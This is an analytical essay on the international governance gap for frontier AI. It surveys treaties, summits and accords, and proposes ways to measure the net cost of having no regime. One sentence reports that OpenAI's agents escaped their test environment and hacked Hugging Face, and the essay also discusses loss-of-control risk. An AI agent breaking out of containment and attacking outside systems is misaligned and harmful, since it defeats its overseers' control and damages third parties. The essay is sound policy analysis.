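# Evidence on the costs of lacking a coordinated international regime for frontier AI

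## What an international regime is and what existed for frontier AI in December 2026

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make these models, and people in nearly every country use them. No worldwide treaty governs them and no international agency inspects them. During 2026 a growing number of governments, scientists and company executives argued that this absence was already causing harm or soon would. The US government disagreed, and held that global controls would only hold the technology back. Judging between these positions requires knowing what was missing and what a regime would have changed.

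### Rules and administration

In 1982 the American political scientist Stephen Krasner gave what became the standard definition of an international regime: a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general standards of behaviour, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how the parties make and carry out joint decisions. Krasner's definition requires expectations to converge, but it does not require a treaty or an agency. If sixty governments sign a declaration and none expects the others to act on it, they do not yet have a regime.

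Governments can share a rule without sharing its administration. If two countries both require developers to test a model before release, but neither tells the other when a model fails, neither gains much from the other's rule. Administration covers inspection (someone outside the company checks), reporting (the parties tell one another what went wrong), joint decisions (a procedure for acting together when, say, a model crosses some danger threshold) and enforcement (a consequence for whoever breaks the rule). It is usually harder to agree on than the rule, since it means letting outsiders in. Governments can also share administration with hardly any rule behind it, as with a hotline between two capitals.

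Political scientists use the term "regime complex", introduced by Kal Raustiala and David Victor in 2004, for a set of overlapping agreements and bodies in which none has authority over the rest. The term fits frontier AI in December 2026 better than "no regime" does, though the complex is thin.

### The inventory

The bodies with the widest membership have the least power. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 member states. No state or company has any obligation to either body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented its first report. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they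 thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel can work quickly, however, and in September it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

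A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Its declarations are statements of principle. The United States, Britain and China all signed the one at Bletchley. In Paris in February 2025, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, 61 states including China endorsed open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced a more specific commitment, with leading developers promising to publish safety frameworks that state the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. Each company sets that level and judges whether its own models have reached it.

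President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to go further on 9 November 2026, at a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warning of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm that crosses borders.

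On paper, the Call is the closest thing to a full regime that anyone has signed, but it is in effect a promise to design one. *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, by the news agency dpa-AFX, named only six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but are not on that list. Seven companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) noted that the French communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions.

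Government AI safety institutes do the practical testing. In 2024, ten of these institutes or their equivalents formed an international network, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China. They compare methods and run joint exercises, but they have no shared right to examine a model, so each institute negotiates its own access. The American institute, for example, signed voluntary pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, as Tanner and colleagues report, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

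Only two instruments in the inventory are legally binding. One is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may exempt national security and have wide discretion over how to deal with private companies. Each state oversees its own compliance and reports periodically to a conference of the parties. The convention has no provisions specific to frontier models.

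The EU's AI Act matters more here because it applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. As passed in 2024, the act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, from August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. (The postponement that the EU agreed in 2026 covered a different part of the act, the obligations for "high-risk" uses.) Many American developers are therefore already subject to an enforceable foreign rule. The act has two gaps. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests. It also requires incident reports to go only to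 the Commission and, where appropriate, to national authorities inside the EU, and obliges nobody to warn a government outside it.

The two leading AI powers have much less between them. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, matches it in substance, so there is little doubt that the two sides reached an agreement, but its terms are less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained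 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel would be needed if an AI agent from one country strayed into the other's infrastructure, because the agent's home government would have to persuade the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, saw no clear way for it to do so.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on military decisions. Most of what is known about it comes from a television interview with Bessent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of a much narrower bar on autonomy for "major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*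 (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua had Xi speaking only of keeping AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is best read as a shared principle, similar to the one Joe Biden and Xi stated in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The last arrangement is a domestic one, an accord that several American companies have signed with the White House. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 to set dates for it, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review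 compliance. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so there was no record of compliance to judge. The accord belongs in this inventory because much of frontier AI comes from the United States. The country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. What these companies agree to at home therefore affects everyone, although no other government has a say in it.

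| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Incident reporting | Outside verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No one | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Signatory companies, by promise | General transparency only | At the company's discretion | None |
| Paris Call | Six states and signatory companies, by promise | Promised; mechanism under study | Promised | None |
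| Network of safety institutes | No one | None | Only with the company's consent | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Ratifying states, by law | State reports, not incident reports | Conference of the parties | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers on the EU market, by law | Mandatory, to the Commission | By the Commission | Fines |
| US-China incident channel | Two governments, by promise | Yes, for undefined "incidents" | None | None |
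| US-China military understanding | Two governments, by promise | None | None | None |
| White House accord | Signatory US companies, by promise | None announced | Auditors whom the companies hire | None announced |

The absence of a regime is therefore a matter of degree. There are many shared principles, and even the US and Chinese governments say that people should stay in control, but there is little reporting, verification or enforcement. Apart from the EU's rules, no international rule requires developers to report accidents, gives outsiders a right to check a model, or imposes penalties. Blaming a particular loss on the lack of a regime therefore means blaming the lack of one or more of these three functions.

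### Who wants more, and who does not

The most prominent call for more international coordination came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway on 21 September 2026. Their text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross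 capability thresholds. According to Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

These requests closely match the empty columns, but so far they are only requests. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The countries that matter most had also not signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories. Not all of them oppose the idea. France later organised the Paris Call, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during his country's presidency of the G20.

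Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) summarises the briefings. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and fast systems for classifying and reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding verification and a notification system for incidents relevant to global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging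 Face had been the target in July, wanted developers to hand over full records of what their agents did.

The four disagreed about much else. Bengio told the Council that companies were choosing to race and could slow down. Delangue worried more about power concentrating in a few companies and countries, and recommended open-source AI, which is his company's business. But all four wanted more incident reporting than existed, including the two who run frontier laboratories and would have to do the reporting.

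China also wants more international governance, on its own terms. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the UN Security Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for all humanity, as The News International reported in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He gave development and security equal weight, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Beijing prefers the UN framework but is also founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July. They present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is a very different role from inspection. Many poorer countries may find that emphasis attractive. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group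 to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some supporters of more governance therefore want access and training, while others want testing and verification.

The United States explicitly rejects global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said so in February, before the September meetings, as The Telegraph India reported in *We reject global AI governance*. At the Security Council, he argued on grounds of accountability that Americans' elected representatives will legislate for Americans, and that other nations should do the same for their own people. He also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express, and he wanted the Council to share best practices that build domestic capacity. He also expects prosperity to come from countries that adopt the technology and companies that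 build it responsibly, not from a global regulator, as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

The administration objects to supranational authority, but it accepts some cooperation and oversight. It negotiated the channel with China, and under an executive order of June 2026 it asks developers for voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Thirty-four other countries joined it that month in a statement urging a pro-growth approach to AI. The camps overlap, since Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain initiative, in June and signed the Nordic call in September.

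Some critics of the companies doubt the value of a new regime for different reasons. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told the news agency AWP that governments have lost control of the companies, not the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He thinks the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. If he is right, some of the harm that people attribute to the missing regime comes from not enforcing existing law.

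## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Whether Spielkamp is right about unenforced law depends on what would have happened under a regime, and most public statements are too vague to settle that. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid progress only once "the costs of inaction" become too great. They also write that the costs of AI governance failure are "still poorly understood". Both statements may be true, but nobody can tell whether these costs are growing without first defining what they include.

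No evidence could refute the claim that "the world lacks a regime and harm follows", because there will always be some harm and one can always imagine a regime that would have prevented it. The claim becomes testable when its proponents specify the regime, the outcome, the period and the people whose losses count.

### Four things to fix

Which losses can be attributed to the lack of a regime depends on which regime is meant. When OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a duty to warn would have applied only after the escape, whereas an outside inspection of the test environment might have come before it. Someone who says that "a regime" would have helped needs to say which of these they mean.

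It is hard to choose which outcome to measure. Oran Young, in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), separates a regime's outputs (the regulations and bodies that put it into practice) from its outcomes (changes in how people behave), and both from progress on the problem itself. Many states could adopt a rule without anything changing. People care about the problem itself, but data on it are scarce and arrive late. Helm and Sprinz faced this difficulty when they studied acid rain in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000). They chose to measure the percentage by which each country cut its emissions, which is close to the damage and reliably recorded. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be something like days of independent testing. Testing could increase without harm falling, so a separate argument would be needed to connect the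 two.

The period matters because a regime's costs start with the negotiations, while its benefits may take years to appear. Young notes that the European air pollution regime was slow to gain traction, while the regime for North Pacific fur seals succeeded for a time and then failed. An early assessment could easily have wrongly ranked the fur seal regime above the air pollution one. A ten-year period is also difficult to use for frontier AI because it covers systems nobody can yet describe.

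Whether the lack of a regime does harm can depend on whose losses are counted, as it did with acid rain in Europe. Experts thought Britain would have cut its sulphur emissions by 29% between 1980 and 1993 with no treaty at all, and Helm and Sprinz treat this as the cut that suited Britain. The cut that suited Europe as a whole was 71%, because much of the damage from British sulphur fell on other countries. A strict regime would therefore have made Europe better off overall but Britain worse off. Frontier AI may well divide countries' interests in a similar way, since a few countries host the developers and nearly all have users.

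For example, one claim that meets all four conditions is that, from 2027 to 2029, requiring American, Chinese and European developers to warn any affected government within 72 hours would cut the losses that incidents cause outside the developer's home country by at least a tenth. The claim may be false, but it is clear what evidence would count against it.

### How the absence of a regime could cause loss

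In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane asked why self-interested states build regimes. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law settled who was liable, everyone had full information and bargaining took no effort or money. World politics usually lacks all three conditions, and Keohane argued that regimes supply partial substitutes. They give states information about what the others are doing. They make bargaining easier, because states can reuse a forum and its rules instead of starting afresh with each problem. They also give each state reason to expect the others to comply, since a state caught cheating damages its reputation for later deals.

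Keohane's theory explains why states might want a regime, but it does not show that a particular regime would work. It also poses a problem for the view that lacking a regime causes large losses. If the gains from a regime were large and obvious to the states that matter, those states would have had a reason to build one. The absence of a regime is therefore weak evidence that they expect small gains, though it is equally consistent with bargaining that is too difficult or too slow.

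The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, briefly notes that people often use AI systems, and suffer harm from them, outside the country where the systems were built. It says that without strong coordination, governments find it harder to deal with such harm, firms that relocate to avoid strict rules, differences in governments' capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. It also lists drawbacks of coordination, namely some loss of sovereignty, less regulatory experimentation, long negotiations and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions. Bengio and colleagues do not quantify the benefits or the drawbacks, and they leave open where coordination is needed and in what form.

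The passage, together with Keohane's theory and work on competition and emergencies, suggests five ways in which the lack of a regime could lead to losses. Each involves something that an observer could in principle count.

| Route | Observable measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Notification lag: time between an incident and the moment the affected party is told | Hours |
| Competition that cuts safety effort | Independent testing before release | Working days per model |
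| Regulatory arbitrage | Share of frontier training that moves to a laxer country after a new rule | Percentage points |
| Incompatible national rules | Extra compliance work for each further country | Staff hours per model |
| Uncoordinated response in a crisis | Time from the first alert to an agreed joint step | Hours |

Outsiders lack information that developers have, such as which safety problems arose during development and how a model did in internal tests. A government can legislate for companies on its own soil, but it has much less hold over foreign ones. The notification lag measures part of this problem, but a delay does harm only if the affected party could have used the time to act. The lag also leaves out incidents that a developer never disclosed, which may be the worst ones.

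Competition affects safety through what each developer expects its rivals to do. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one, and that countries face a similar trade-off if they believe others are not taking comparable measures. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to free-riding. Each developer bears the cost of its own safety work but shares the benefit with everyone, so it has a reason to rely on the efforts of others. The paper also notes that a very large state may gain so much from safety that it pays for it whatever others do. In that case, the lack of a regime would not necessarily lead to a shortfall in safety. Shorter testing is not necessarily evidence of a shortfall either, because better tools can shorten testing without weakening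 it.

A company's move abroad counts as regulatory arbitrage only if a rule caused it, so building a data centre in another country because electricity is cheap there does not count. But a credible threat to leave can weaken a rule before any company moves, and counting relocations would miss that effect.

Incompatible rules can cause losses even when each country's rules are sensible. Developers may have to run much the same test twice in different formats, or they may keep a product out of a small market where compliance is not worth the trouble. But part of this loss comes with a benefit, because when governments try different approaches, everyone learns which ones work. Bengio and colleagues list this regulatory experimentation among the things that coordination reduces.

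The last route concerns what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, so that in an emergency those involved would hold crucial conversations for the first time or without knowing how the others reason. Organisations that plan separately may duplicate work, adopt procedures that clash or leave gaps that each thinks another is covering. In other fields, the International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting an outbreak, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so that nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. Real AI crises on this scale are rare, so most data on response times would have to come from exercises.

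These routes overlap, so adding up separate estimates for the five will count some losses twice. For example, if a company reduces its testing because a rival has moved to a laxer country, the loss falls under both competition and arbitrage.

### Gross and net cost

Let L₀ be the loss over the chosen period without the regime. This is not the loss in a world without any rules. National law, company policy and existing agreements all continue to operate in L₀, including the EU's AI Act. Let L₁ be the loss with a specified regime that governments could actually achieve, and let C be what that regime itself would cost, in everything from inspectors' salaries to delayed products. Then:

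gross cost of absence = L₀ − L₁

net cost of absence = L₀ − L₁ − C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI incidents would cost the world $10 billion a year without the regime and $7 billion with it, and that the regime would cost $2 billion a year to run and obey. The gross cost of absence is then $3 billion a year, and the net cost is $1 billion. The attributable share, meaning the part of the loss that the regime would have removed, is 30%. If the regime cost $4 billion a year to run and obey, the net cost would be minus $1 billion, and the world would be better off without the regime even if it worked as intended.

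The gross cost is the difference between two large uncertain numbers, which makes it much more uncertain than either. If both loss figures could be wrong by 10% in either direction, L₀ lies between $9 billion and $11 billion and L₁ between $6.3 billion and $7.7 billion, so the gross cost could be anywhere from $1.3 billion to $4.7 billion. Subtracting C gives a net cost between minus $0.7 billion and $2.7 billion, so even its sign is in doubt. Estimating the difference directly, by judging which incidents the regime would have changed, is usually better.

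### The effectiveness score

Researchers on environmental treaties have worked on a closely related problem for decades. Helm and Sprinz proposed a score that places a regime's results on a line between two imagined worlds:

effectiveness = (actual − no-regime) ÷ (ideal − no-regime)

"Actual" is what happened under the regime, "no-regime" is what would have happened without it, and "ideal" is what a perfect regime would have achieved. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything possible.

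We can add to the invented numbers above a loss of $4 billion a year under a perfect regime. If governments adopted the achievable regime and it performed as expected, its score would be (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or 0.5. The score is quite sensitive to the estimated loss without a regime. If that loss would really have been $8 billion, the same result scores only 0.25, and if it would have been $12 billion, the result scores about 0.63.

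The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 obliged its parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Across the 25 European countries in Helm and Sprinz's study, including some that never signed, emissions fell by 49%. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities. The researchers combined these answers with the estimates of a long-standing specialist on the treaty. They estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41% anyway, for reasons such as better technology, growing public concern and the collapse of eastern European economies. The ideal cut was 62%, and the treaty scored 0.39. (The rounded percentages give 0.38.) The companion treaty on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31, based on a single expert's judgement.

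The two end points come from game theory. Without a regime, each country cuts emissions until a further cut would cost it more than the damage it avoids at home, ignoring the damage its pollution does abroad. Under a perfect regime, each country counts the damage avoided abroad as well. Helm and Sprinz used the experts' no-regime figures to infer how much each government cared about damage, and then calculated the perfect-regime figures from that. They regard this as an advantage because it keeps the two end points consistent, but it also means that any error in the no-regime figures carries over into the perfect-regime ones. The perfect-regime figures also depend on how fast damage is assumed to rise with pollution. Assuming that damage rises in proportion to pollution would have given substantially lower scores.

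When no regime exists, the actual outcome is the no-regime outcome, so the score is 0 by definition, whether the losses are trivial or enormous. The informative quantity is the denominator, which Helm and Sprinz call the regime potential. It is the distance between the outcome without a regime and the best outcome any regime could produce. The gross cost of absence is the part of that distance that an achievable regime would cover. In the two air pollution cases, that part was well under half.

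### Are the end points guesses?

Young objected to the whole procedure in 2001. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) sets out his objections and then answers them. Young argued that the no-regime end point was unreliable in both theory and practice. In theory, it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no country can do better by changing only its own policy, and many games have several of these. It also excludes informal cooperation, so it describes a worst case and makes the regime look more effective than it is. The game also omits population, economic growth and technology, which affect the outcome too. In practice, the no-regime figure comes from experts' opinions about a world that nobody has seen. Young objected to the ideal end point as well, because people disagree about what "optimal" means. And because the score measures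 only one dimension, a regime could score highly on pollution while its side effects made the world worse off.

Hovi and colleagues conceded the point about multiple equilibria. They rejected the charge that their baseline was a worst case, because the experts knew how much countries had cooperated before the treaty and accounted for it. They acknowledged that the model omits important forces, but replied that every model in political science does, and that Young had offered nothing better. Their most useful argument is that a biased baseline gives the wrong size for an effect but can give the right direction. If the same bias affects the scores before and after a change of rules, comparing them still shows whether the change helped. They also recommended reporting how far a score moves when an input changes, trying several methods on the same case to see if the results agree, and choosing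 counterfactuals that change as little history as possible.

Young (2003) objected in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* that neither end point had been fixed and that a faulty measure is not obviously better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* that their method was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed, and that most alternatives can show whether a regime made a difference but not whether it solved the problem. In 2011 Young still described the score as attractive in concept but hard to put into practice.

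The disagreement about what is optimal does not affect the net cost formula for frontier AI, which uses only the loss without a regime and the loss with an achievable one. The no-regime baseline is still a problem, and a worse one than for acid rain, where experts were looking back on thirteen years of measured emissions. The argument about direction helps somewhat when comparing two proposed regimes, such as a reporting duty and an inspection duty. The loss without a regime, L₀, is the same for both and cancels out, so an error in it cannot change which regime is better, though it can still change whether either is worth having.

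There is also a practical reason to choose a comparison that changes little history. Obliging developers to warn governments outside the EU would have changed only a clause or two of the EU's AI Act. But if the United States and China had accepted mutual inspection in 2023, so much else would have been different that almost any estimate of the losses in that world could be defended.

### Comparisons that mislead

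A common mistake is to compare the present with a perfect regime, in which every state joins, nobody cheats and inspectors miss nothing. In the invented example, this puts the cost of absence at $6 billion instead of the correct $3 billion. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a regime because it would be imperfect. Under Mengesha's standard, which is fair to both sides, an arrangement should measurably improve coordination compared with the status quo but need not offer guarantees.

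Another mistake is to treat all the harm that AI does as the cost of having no regime, which in the example would mean reporting the full $10 billion. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) comes close to this. It presents the thousands of sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced, without the consent of the people in them, as a case study of what happens without international coordination. The harm was real, but counting it as a cost of having no regime requires showing that an international rule would have stopped the images sooner than national law could, and by how much. If a single government with the will to act could have stopped them just as soon, the harm is a cost of weak national enforcement.

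Finally, people sometimes add the damage from a possible catastrophe to the damage from events that have happened. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that are already materialising, with documented harm, such as fraud and non-consensual imagery, from risks that are uncertain but could be severe. The evidence for the uncertain risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. These risks have to enter the calculation in a different form from realised losses, which an accountant could in principle find.

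### Expected loss

That form is the expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If p₀ is the probability of a catastrophe over the period without the regime, p₁ the probability with it, and D the damage, the catastrophe's contribution to the gross cost of absence is:

(p₀ − p₁) × D

The regime gets credit only for the reduction in probability, and never for the whole of D.

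In another invented example, a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a regime would lower its probability over ten years by a fifth. If the probability without the regime, p₀, is 1%, the regime removes 0.2 percentage points and the catastrophe contributes $20 billion to the result. The contribution is $2 billion if p₀ is 0.1% and $200 billion if it is 10%. The ordinary incidents in the earlier example add $30 billion over the same ten years. The catastrophe could therefore be a minor part of the total or most of it, depending on a probability that no record of past cases can establish. People also disagree about D, but informed people can differ about p₀ by a factor of a hundred or more, which changes the catastrophe's contribution by the same factor.

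The reduction, p₀ − p₁, is even less certain than p₀. Two people might agree that the danger is 5% but disagree about whether inspections would lower it. The reduction could also be negative if strict rules drove development into countries with weaker oversight, in which case the regime would add to the expected loss.

Another approach is to ask how much the regime would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe to justify its cost. At $2 billion a year, the hypothetical regime costs $20 billion over the decade. Ignoring ordinary incidents, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. Sceptics and supporters can debate that number more productively than whether AI is dangerous.

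A long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the expected loss had been small. If the true probability of catastrophe were 10% per decade, the chance of three decades passing without one would still be about 73%.

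## Separating the missing regime from other causes

Ordinary AI incidents, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that editors compile mostly from press reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. No worldwide regime existed in any of these years, but the 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 has several explanations besides that absence, and some of them would have pushed the count up under almost any regime.

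### What the count measures

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. A regime is supposed to lower the harm per use, but the count can rise even as harm per use falls if use or reporting grows fast enough.

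Use grew fast. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 451 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. If each June represents its whole year and ChatGPT represents AI in general, the AIID recorded 0.52 incidents per million daily messages in 2024 and 0.14 in 2025, a fall of 73%. Counting users instead of messages gives a smaller fall. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures showing that ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. Using the midpoint for each year gives a fall from 1.06 to 0.63 incidents per million weekly users, or 41%. The incident rate rose only if the relevant kind of use grew by less than 55%.

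Neither denominator is good. According to MIT's classification of the database, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and ChatGPT traffic is a poor guide to how many people use those systems. These tools have also improved. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, as deepfakes became more convincing and easier to make. More capable tools can raise the harm per use even if governance doesn't change.

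In a detailed case study, Mengesha and colleagues examined conversations in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but a couple of the twelve summarised harm to large numbers of people, so the 2025 entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Using OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how its models respond, the researchers estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm grew sixfold measured by entries, several thousandfold measured by the cases they represented, and by two-thirds on the researchers' estimate. The number of conversations in which it could have happened tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. This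 estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The researchers gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell.

Press attention also affects the count. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns of bias in both directions, since public interest in AI brings in more reports but journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. The OECD, whose monitor automatically collects incidents from news in many languages, found that incidents were increasing but remained a stable proportion of all the AI-related events it detected.

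In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AIID's press-based count of driverless-car incidents with mandatory reports from California, where companies that test driverless cars must report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Part of the mismatch comes from scope, since the AIID series also included Tesla crashes and crashes in other states. But the mandatory record had turning points in 2020, 2021 and 2023 that did not appear in the AIID series.

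It is not even clear what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no exact start or end date, and it is unclear whether it was one incident or one per family. Totals for past years also keep changing because editors add old events. The 108 records they created between November 2025 and January 2026 include one, noted by Atherton (2026), about an event from 2020. The editing rules change too. The version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that took effect in October 2026 (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes clear that a coordinated campaign and a notable event within it may each have a record, which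 could raise later totals. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure.

Even a perfect count would measure only L₀, the loss without a regime. No country or year shows L₁, the loss with one.

### Coding incidents for relevance to a regime

The database would be more useful for judging whether a regime could have mattered if each entry recorded whether a frontier model was involved and which countries the developer, the user and the people harmed were in. It would also help to name the specific rule that could have interrupted the events that led to the harm, such as a duty to warn, independent testing or outside inspection, and to note whether a national law already forbade the conduct. Recording the dates when the developer and the affected party each learned of the harm would make it possible to calculate the notification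 lag.

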